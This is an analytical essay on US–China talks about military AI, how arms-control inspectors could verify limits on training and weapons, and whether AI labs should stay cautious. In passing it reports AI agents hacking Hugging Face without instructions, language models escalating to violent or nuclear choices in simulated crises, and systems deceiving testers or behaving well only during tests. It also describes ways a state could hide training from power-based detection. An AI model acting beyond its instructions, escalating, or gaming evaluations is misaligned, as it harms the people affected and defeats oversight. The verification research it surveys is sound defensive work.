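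Official talks on AI resumed under Trump. Trump and Xi discussed a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's economic chief, He Lifeng, worked out more of it in September. After the leaders' summit later that month, a White House fact sheet announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

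The channel could be useful in an emergency. In July a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, though no one at OpenAI intended it. If agents like these broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz notes that the two sides have not said which incidents the channel covers or what they would have to tell each other. The channel also doesn't oblige either side to limit its military AI.

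The boldest claim is that Trump and Xi agreed, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent told CNBC this the next day, but in the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both statements.

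Under the first version, using a drone that picks its own target after launch would presumably break the agreement. The second would hardly constrain anyone, since presidents and generals already decide whether to start a major operation. An army could send a thousand autonomous drones into battle and still comply, as long as a person gave the order to begin.

Both versions come from Bessent, who runs the Treasury rather than the armed forces. Other accounts support him only in general terms. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of moderate regulation for safety. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning military decisions. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times report, says the White House did not respond to a request for further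 comment. On the same day as the bilateral meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). So the leaders were willing to put a statement about nuclear war in writing, but apparently did not do the same for the reported rule on military AI.

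Bessent's account is still plausible. It resembles what Li Chijiang said in Spain, and neither government would have to change much to comply with the narrower version. But because compliance would require so little, a state that intended to race could agree as easily as one that did not, so the agreement offers a rival little assurance. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. Hegseth had announced plans in September for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

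### Using a weapon and building one

Most of these agreements concern how armed forces use AI. A rule on use might require a commander to approve each strike, or forbid attacks on people by machines alone. An army could obey such a rule and still build the most capable systems it can. A limit on development would apply earlier. It might forbid a state to build or test a certain kind of weapon, or to train a model beyond some level of ability.

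The Political Declaration covers development only as a matter of good engineering. Endorsing states should document their systems, define what they are for and test them. Following this advice would give an army better weapons, which may be safer for civilians and its own soldiers, but it would not restrain the army. One of the declaration's stated aims is to preserve states' ability to develop military AI responsibly. The Red Cross, according to Anews, goes further by proposing to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict both the development and the use of all others.

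Labs have set limits on how their models are used and on who can access certain capabilities, but only the limits on use have a counterpart in what states are discussing. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare resembles what the campaigners in Geneva want from states. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of a capability, and no agreement between states restricts any army's access to a capability of that kind. The Geneva talks cover lethal weapons that select and attack targets, so they don't cover a model that breaks into computer networks. Restricted release seems to delay foreign militaries most in hacking, but states have agreed less about hacking than about drones.

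A rule on use is nonetheless easier for states to accept, because it lets them keep pace with a rival in case the rule collapses. But since the rival can do the same, the rule does little to remove the fear of being overtaken. If a permitted drone differs from a forbidden one only in whether its software waits for an operator's approval, a state could quickly break its promise by changing the software.

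### Have the labs' norms travelled?

If the labs had influenced these agreements, the agreements should contain practices or ideas that someone took from the labs. There is more evidence of similar practices and ideas than of anyone taking them from the labs.

The agreements on weapons mostly have other origins. Steene and Jenks trace parts of the Political Declaration to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI, and note that one measure closely matches a NATO principle. The Geneva talks began before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Anthropic insisted on keeping people in control of lethal weapons, it was taking a position that diplomats had been debating for more than a decade. There is no sign that its stand was connected to what Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

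Ideas about the dangers of advanced models are a better candidate. The document from A Coruña warns that progress might outpace testing methods, and it names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. A Chinese technical committee on cybersecurity has issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao points out that the framework names the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their testers or breaking out of test environments. It also calls for developers to check safety during training. American labs have raised the same risks for years.

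Chinese officials may have learned of these risks from the labs' publications, from Chinese researchers, or from publicly reported incidents such as the Hugging Face hack. Zhao does not say which. He says that the framework is guidance, and that China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company offers an AI service to the public. A model that the PLA runs for its own staff is not such a service. So even if officials got the idea from the labs, they seem not to have applied it to the armed forces, and the European Union's AI Act has roughly the same limit.

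The most promising development is a reported plan for the United States and China to exchange their practices for testing models before release. Labs developed much of this testing, and government institutes such as CAISI now do it too. If China's testers changed their methods as a result, a practice that began in the labs would have become part of an agreement between rival states. This is the groundwork route, and it requires little trust between the two sides. But the exchange is still only a plan, and it concerns models intended for public release. An army can adapt a model after those tests or train one that never goes through them.

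The labs' capabilities probably contributed more to the incident channel than their caution did. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that Mythos alarmed Beijing and that calls for common safety standards grew more urgent after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can interest governments in a danger by showing that it is real, even if they don't adopt the company's rules for dealing with it.

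### Should labs take part in confidence-building?

The same Straits Times article lists the absence of the private sector among the reasons to doubt that the alert system will work. The signatories at A Coruña gave companies a small role. They promised to support joint research on making AI secure and reliable, and to tell their industries about the summit's principles. They also invited companies to improve how people and machines work together. The trust-building measures, such as crisis communication, are only for states.

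Governments have a good practical reason to involve the labs more. When an AI agent escapes and attacks someone's network, the lab that runs it has the logs and may be the only party that can tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. An official in Washington couldn't use the new channel well without that information. The simplest improvement would be for each government to require its labs to report serious incidents at once, and for the two governments to agree on which incidents they will pass on to each other. Labs could also join the table-top exercises that the REAIM document recommends, in which officials rehearse a crisis on paper. Joining would cost little and reveal few secrets.

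It is harder to say whether the other side would believe the lab. The NSA has tested versions of Mythos against Chinese networks, so an American assurance that a runaway agent caused an intrusion would sound self-serving. A lab could support its account by sharing part of its logs, but these might reveal how the model works or who uses it. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside the labs with continuing access to training. They could vouch for a lab's account of an accident more credibly than the lab itself, if Beijing accepted their independence. As Zhao describes them, China's rules don't provide for independent evaluators in Chinese labs, so Washington would have to rely on the Chinese government's word.

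Labs could also do harm by taking part. Chinese officials already have reason to see Anthropic's models as assets of the American state, and seating the company beside American diplomats would strengthen that impression. It would help to confine labs to facts about their own systems, such as what a model did and how they tested it. Labs cannot promise how an army will use a model, as Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon showed.

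## Could anyone verify that an army is holding back?

If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions, neither has a way to check that the other is complying. Researchers who study verification are cautiously hopeful about detecting very large training runs, because a state would struggle to hide the chips and electricity they use. They know much less about how to check small military models or the software inside a weapon. Most verification methods also require the inspected state's consent, which no state has yet given for military AI.

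### Why an inspector could miss the difference

Arms inspectors usually measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

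No comparable instrument exists for software, and an army could change a drone's code as soon as the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest devices that continuously monitor the code for changes, or hardware that permanently fixes the permitted code. But if an army improved its software just before a war, the monitoring devices would detect the change and its rivals might conclude that it was cheating. Permanent code would stop the army from correcting faults or adapting to new jamming. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) considers it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

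General models raise a different problem. The same model can summarise hospital records or intercepted messages, so finding one on an army's servers proves very little. To learn how the army uses it, inspectors would need to see secret instructions and data, which is why Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe placed AI in an arms control "dead zone". A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that solving one part of the problem can make another worse. For instance, better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations but also lets them infer more about everything else they see.

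### When states have restrained their weapons

Lamberth and Scharre reviewed past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on whether an agreement is desirable and feasible. An agreement is desirable when the weapon seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it, states can see whether others obey it, and few states have to agree.

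The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is one of arms control's successes. The rule is simple and concerns the weapon's purpose, so it did not depend on predicting how powerful lasers would become. Armies also gave up little by accepting it. They may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the American think tank CNAS.

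Early rules on submarine warfare required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but the rules failed because a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A rule that drones must wait for a human decision could fail for a similar reason. An enemy can jam the link to the operator, so an army might obey the rule in peacetime and drop it in the first week of a war.

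Military AI does poorly on most of these criteria. Armed forces expect a great deal from it, nobody has a precise definition of it, and many countries can build the simpler kinds. The most advanced models are a partial exception because few countries can train them. Lamberth and Scharre consider a complete ban unrealistic but think narrow limits on particular uses might work.

They also found that it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. States mostly comply because they fear that others will respond in kind. James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." If that holds for AI, the main weakness of the reported Shenzhen agreement is that neither side can see whether the other is keeping it.

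### What a training run needs

Most technical work on verification concerns computing power, or "compute". The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI needs compute and that states can control where the hardware goes. How much this helps verification depends on the size of the model.

The best public example of a large training run is Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) cite Meta's figures for 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They also estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts (MW), including servers and networking, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

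The table applies that figure to Meta's run and to two smaller, hypothetical ones. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the last column assumes it achieves 40% of this in practice.

| Training run | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Power | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 54 days of training | 16,384 | 54 | 21.2 million | 25 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Open model trained further on another model's answers (illustrative) | 256 | 10 | 61,000 | 0.4 MW | 9 × 10²² |
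| Drone vision model (illustrative) | 8 | 7 | 1,300 | 0.01 MW | 2 × 10²¹ |

Meta's run used about 32 gigawatt-hours of electricity in those 54 days. It also needed many people on site. The cluster stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and repairing such clusters often means unplugging a part or cleaning a cable by hand. The need for on-site repairs is the main reason Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed.

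Training the drone model takes about one sixteen-thousandth as many chip-hours as Meta's run. A single server in almost any building could do it in a week, and the trained model then runs on the drone's own chip. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the training would take less than 1% of the chip-hours in Meta's run.

The distilled model in the middle row is cheap to train because it learns from the answers of a model that someone else has already paid to train. The lab behind that original model might notice unusual traffic, as Anthropic did, but treaty inspectors counting chips in the copying country would see only a modest cluster doing ordinary work.

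*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed treaties that would cap the size of a training run, at limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Meta's run exceeds two of these limits. The strictest proposal has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of a finished model, so it would allow the distilled model. It would also require inspectors to monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. None of the four proposals would restrict the drone model.

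### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot check what a data centre is doing unless they know it exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because so few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the essential lithography machines. An agreement could require each chip to be registered at the factory and tracked to a declared data centre, where inspectors would count the chips and install cameras.

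Every country with chip factories or data centres would have to consent to inspections. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if they had access. Verifiers might eventually be able to check a chip's reported location by timing its replies to servers around the world. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, so this would need much better security.

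Registering chips from now on would miss any that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which public information links 15.7 million to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That would still be enough for about 60 clusters the size of Meta's.

Inspectors can search satellite images for data centres without anyone's consent. A data centre that draws 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, usually has larger cooling equipment than most buildings of its size. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four below that level. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.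 Electricity records might help if utilities cooperate, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip centre.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state deliberately hid a facility, investigators could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes Meta's cluster. A state could also split the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Four such clusters would have more chips than Meta used.

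### Telling what the chips are doing

At a known data centre, a power meter may be enough to detect training. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less, so power use rises and falls about once a second. It has no such regular rhythm when the chips are answering users' requests.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in the power supply of a whole facility. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or connections slow down, so the method uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking drifting signals. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings. It also raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without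 such a run. At a site with no such runs, that is nearly three false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one defeated the method. Greatly varying the amount of work in each cycle hid up to 73% of the recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this way of hiding also took 93 to 267% more computation to train the model equally well. If the same held for Meta's run, its 54 days would become roughly 104 to 198 days on the same chips.

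These results all come from simulated data, so someone still has to test the method at a real data centre. Machinery with a similar cycle could also cause false alarms. The operator would have to let the verifier install a meter and protect it from tampering, and the meter's readings would not show whether a model was military or civilian.

Records of computation could reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the operator declares its large computing jobs and the verifier repeats parts of them to see whether the results match. The verifier then adds up the chip-hours and checks whether enough are missing for a forbidden run. If a centre with 20,000 chips accounted for 90% of its chip-hours over 54 days, about 2.6 million would be missing. That is only an eighth of what Meta used in that time, but enough to train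 the distilled model in the table 42 times.

To repeat a job, the verifier needs a computer that both sides trust with the code and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and an army would probably be especially reluctant to put classified work on it. Baker and colleagues also consider chips that log their own activity and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. The self-logging chips would give the most complete record, but a state has to trust whoever made them. The PLA would be unlikely to trust a monitoring feature designed in California.

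Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a slow outside connection, which is enough to answer users but not to join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the other methods they describe need years of research.

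People may be the most readily available source of evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. It took a defector to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. But these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run involves many engineers, while a handful of soldiers could adapt a downloaded model for a drone.

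Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for months. They list limits on specialised military models among the rules the system might verify, but acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

### Testing a finished model

A verifier could also test the model itself, for example by asking it to break into a simulated network. The owner would have to provide the model, and the verifier would have to be sure it is the one in use. Modern AI chips have protected areas that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that simple versions of such tests would be possible soon, but that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-equipped state.

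Testing only the products a country sells to the public would miss anything its army keeps to itself. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the test and make its system behave well during it. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that new capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so inspectors could not easily tell how often to return.

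Some dangerous behaviour is also too rare for tests to find reliably. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. If a model took such action an average of once in a thousand crises, a set of a thousand independent tests would miss it more than a third of the time. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no existing method can verify that a military model will not cause a catastrophic escalation.

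Inspectors have little besides compute checks and model tests to verify that an army is holding back on hacking, the area where a lab's restraint seems to delay foreign armies most. A hacking model has no airframe to photograph, and it can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Inspectors would have to detect it during training or persuade the army to submit it for testing.

### Checking human control after an attack

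Since inspectors can't show that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, ICRAC proposes that they check individual attacks afterwards. Each weapon system would keep tamper-proof records of its attacks, and a treaty organisation could ask to see the records of any suspicious attack. The records would have to show that a person directly controlled the attack, not just that someone supervised the machine and could stop it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, also recommends secure records. He counts around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft, so dozens of armies would have to keep such records.

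The army must agree to install the recorder and later to hand over the records. It could still use a second set of weapons without recorders, or claim that the enemy had destroyed the relevant recorders. A record might also show that an operator pressed a button but not whether he looked at the target. Precise times would help, because an operator who approved 60 targets in a minute could hardly have considered each one. Keeping such records is still only a proposal, and no existing agreement requires it.

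Investigators can examine a captured drone without its owner's permission, but only after someone has used it and lost it. According to an article on the national security site Lawfare, not finding a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously, though finding one would not prove that it did. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves to prevent examination.

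Lamberth and Scharre propose regulating what everyone can see instead. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Some Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles, not only those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban would be much easier to verify, but armies would have to give up weapons they value highly. A more modest option is to set rules for visible behaviour, such as how closely an autonomous ship may approach another vessel. The other vessel's crew could see whether the ship complied, but a later software update could change how it behaves.

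### Lessons from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspection has the longest record of checking on hostile states. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three main kinds. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare their nuclear material and international inspectors measure it. To check limits on their arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on satellites and presumably spies, and later also exchanged declarations and inspected each other's bases. An international network of about 300 stations detects nuclear tests by monitoring for shock waves and sampling the air.

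Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used version of each kind. Weaker, earlier versions did fail, because international inspectors concentrated on the facilities a state had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the system. An agreement on AI could repeat this mistake if it monitored only declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus most on misuse of known chips and less on finding hidden ones, although the search for hidden chips fails first as dangerous models need less computing power.

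Baker is fairly optimistic about verification for large training runs. States told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though they feared exposing their secrets. He recommends developing ways to inspect chips without revealing what is on them. He also recommends starting with a limited verification system that states can expand if they become more worried, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

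The nuclear comparison is less encouraging once a model is finished. If inspectors find a secret stock of enriched uranium, a state can hand it over or ship it abroad, but nobody can show that a state has deleted every copy of a model. Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even a treaty with good verification can lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

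Imperfect verification can still be useful. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes a standard set by Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary. Under this standard, a state must be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. Verification might meet this standard for a large training run at a monitored data centre, since the run takes weeks or months and a power meter could reveal it within days. It would not meet the standard for a hidden switch in a drone's software, because an army could turn on the forbidden mode across a whole fleet on the morning of an attack.

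### Limits on military computing alone

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory but write in a personal capacity, want AI researchers to take a leading role in this field. Rival states would first agree which parts of a military system to open to inspection, such as its weights, code, training data or logs. Researchers would also study how AI systems and people on opposing sides could cooperate in a crisis, and how to notice when soldiers are gradually losing control to machines.

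Their most distinctive proposal is to limit and monitor only the computing power used for military AI. They expect less opposition to this than to limits on all advanced AI, which could hold back civilian research and business. They also suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments on autonomous weapons, battlefield decisions and strategic planning to test this.

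This seems doubtful for autonomous weapons, since the drone in the table needs so little computation. The idea seems more promising for large planning systems. But a limit on military computing requires someone to decide which computing is military. Adapting a civilian model takes only a small fraction of the computation used to train it, so a government could stay within its limit by having a company do the original training. Counting that training as military would solve the problem, but it would bring back the limits on civilian AI that Fujimoto and Benz hoped to avoid.

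They consider the objection that their whole approach could fail. They acknowledge that verifying the biological weapons ban has proved politically impossible despite decades of talks, and that military AI is probably harder to verify. In their view, states that think AI arms control is too risky should develop the technology cautiously and keep talking.

### What an army might accept from the labs

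Outsiders can already check more about a frontier lab than about an army. Labs publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. The lab chooses what to include, but outsiders can compare its claims with how the model behaves. Government institutes test some models before or soon after release, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. A few labs have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

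The easiest disclosure for an army to accept would be something like a system card with the sensitive results removed. It would describe how the army tests its systems, who approves their use and what happens after an accident. The countries that signed the A Coruña document already encourage each other to share this kind of information. The card would show rivals that the army has a procedure, but not whether anyone follows it.

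An army could let outsiders test its AI if they are citizens with security clearances. The Pentagon could let CAISI test a military model, and China could use an institute of its own. This might well make the systems safer, but a rival would have little reason to believe the results. It would trust its own inspectors far more, but they are the people an army is least likely to let near its weights, code or targeting data.

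Instruments that reveal little may offer a compromise. A meter on the power cable of a large military data centre would show that training was under way without exposing the model, though a sudden rise in activity might warn a rival of an operation. Sealed records of attacks might also work if the army had to open them only in response to a specific accusation. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could make promises about AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that industry alone will make such tools secure enough for arms control.

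States would probably find it easiest to inspect the labs' own data centres first. Many of these are large enough to see from space, and companies are used to audits. Inspectors there could detect the training of a very large model, whether its eventual customer was a bank or an army. They would not find out if an army downloaded a finished model and adapted it on a few hundred chips of its own.

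## Should labs stay cautious when rival armies may not?

Nobody can yet check most military AI, so a lab has to decide how cautious to be without knowing whether foreign armies are holding back. Some people think caution gives away a military advantage, while others value the extra time it provides. Some critics also think the labs' talk of safety distracts from what armies already do with AI, and others think restricting access makes the rivalry worse.

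### Caution as a gift to rivals

The former official who compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament" was talking about one model at one spy agency, but many people reason the same way about AI in general. They argue that if American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, China catches up and the United States gets nothing in return. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins. NIPP, an American defence think tank, adds that arms control is a poor model for AI because treaties counted weapons, whereas AI is a general capability, and countries compete over the chips, factories, energy and talent it needs.

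Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, offers the most practical version of this argument. American military systems increasingly rely on commercial models, and a rival can start distilling a model as soon as it goes on sale. By the time the Pentagon has built the model into its systems, the advantage may be gone. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon station liaison officers inside frontier labs to learn about new models months before release. When they saw a major advance, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use before public release and adapt the model using data from the field. He cites as precedent a recent executive order that gives federal agencies access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before release.

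Elbaum wants labs to hold models back from everyone except the Pentagon. This would still keep the models from rivals, but it would ruin any chance of reassuring them, because a foreign government that saw a lab withholding a model would have to assume that American forces were already using it.

Elbaum's account of distillation also suggests that caution is less of a disadvantage than Leavy fears. If Chinese labs make much of their progress by copying American models, withholding those models slows China too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that longer delays before release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Slowing development itself would shrink the lead but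 probably not eliminate it.

Suppose American labs lead Chinese labs by seven months and then halve their pace. If the Chinese labs continue at full speed, they catch up in 14 months. If half of their progress depends on following the Americans, their pace falls by a quarter and they catch up in 28 months.

The comparison with disarmament fits a government better than a lab. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, but the NSA still had it, and the Pentagon had other suppliers when it dropped Claude. A lab's caution would disarm its country only if the government could not get a similar model elsewhere.

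A lead in AI models may also matter less in war than in research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one to two years behind America's and putting them into drones, robots and missile targeting sooner. If that is China's strategy, the American military could fall behind even if American labs moved faster.

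### Caution to buy time

The most secure argument for caution holds even if rivals are not cautious. A lab that keeps a strong hacking model from criminals and small armed groups prevents some harm even if the PLA builds its own. The more ambitious argument is that caution also gives everyone time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's models are worth studying. He thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposes three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each frontier lab, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with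 authoritarian ones.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Anthropic also bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

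Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. If projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party took the lead, he writes, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In the second essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

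The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, is more modest. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it at first, and the number later passed 1,300. The letter says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown now. An international effort could include China, but the request concerns AI that speeds up AI research, not weapons.

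A six-week delay could be long enough to secure a model's weights or repair important software, but it will not produce a treaty if a first official meeting takes five years to prepare. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019, with helping to prepare an official US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

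Amodei's plan would also affect armies only indirectly. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check how the company trains a model, but they would learn nothing about what the PLA is building. His example of military domination also fits the plan poorly, because a drone that finds its own targets needs very little from a frontier lab. Slowing the labs would not stop China from building such drones, and it would do little to stop the United States from matching them.

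Amodei's language may make the third step harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci complains that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Amodei may need such language to persuade Washington that a slowdown is safe, but his essays are also read in Beijing.

### Safety language and military use

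Some critics think both camps are arguing about the wrong dangers. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse labs and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vague substitutes that make it easier for armed forces to adopt AI. Engineers call a system safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings, but in AI the word often refers to whether a model follows its developers' intentions.

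Khlaaf and West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of risk in nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI, and Khlaaf and West argue that the labs have therefore set their own. They say labs justify loose limits by citing a race with China and speculative threats to humanity's existence. Armies may then deploy unreliable systems that endanger civilians and their own soldiers and give enemies weaknesses to exploit.

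Talk of a race has helped some companies make sales. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

The labs' safety frameworks also have the gap that Khlaaf and West describe. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not measure how often a targeting system built on that model mistakes a farmer for a soldier.

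Their criticism is less convincing on two points. First, the dangers they called speculative in 2025 became less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions. An army has ordinary engineering reasons to worry about a system that attacks the wrong target. Second, safety arguments sometimes lead labs to refuse military uses. Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it too unreliable, a kind of reason Starr would have recognised. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen their own restrictions.

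But a limit based on reliability needs a numerical threshold, such as how often a weapon may misidentify a target before an army must stop using it. Khlaaf and West want public institutions to set these thresholds, and a company's usage policy is a poor substitute for their decisions.

### Restricted access as a source of division

Chinese officials object to caution that leaves China out, as they did over Mythos. The state newspaper Global Times went further after Amodei's September essay, calling his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

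Anthropic's rules support part of this complaint. Since September 2025 it has refused access to any company, anywhere in the world, that is majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) presented this as an example of putting America's national security first. The rule treats a Chinese-owned hospital supplier the same as a Chinese arms maker, so it is hard to see it as a rule against misuse alone.

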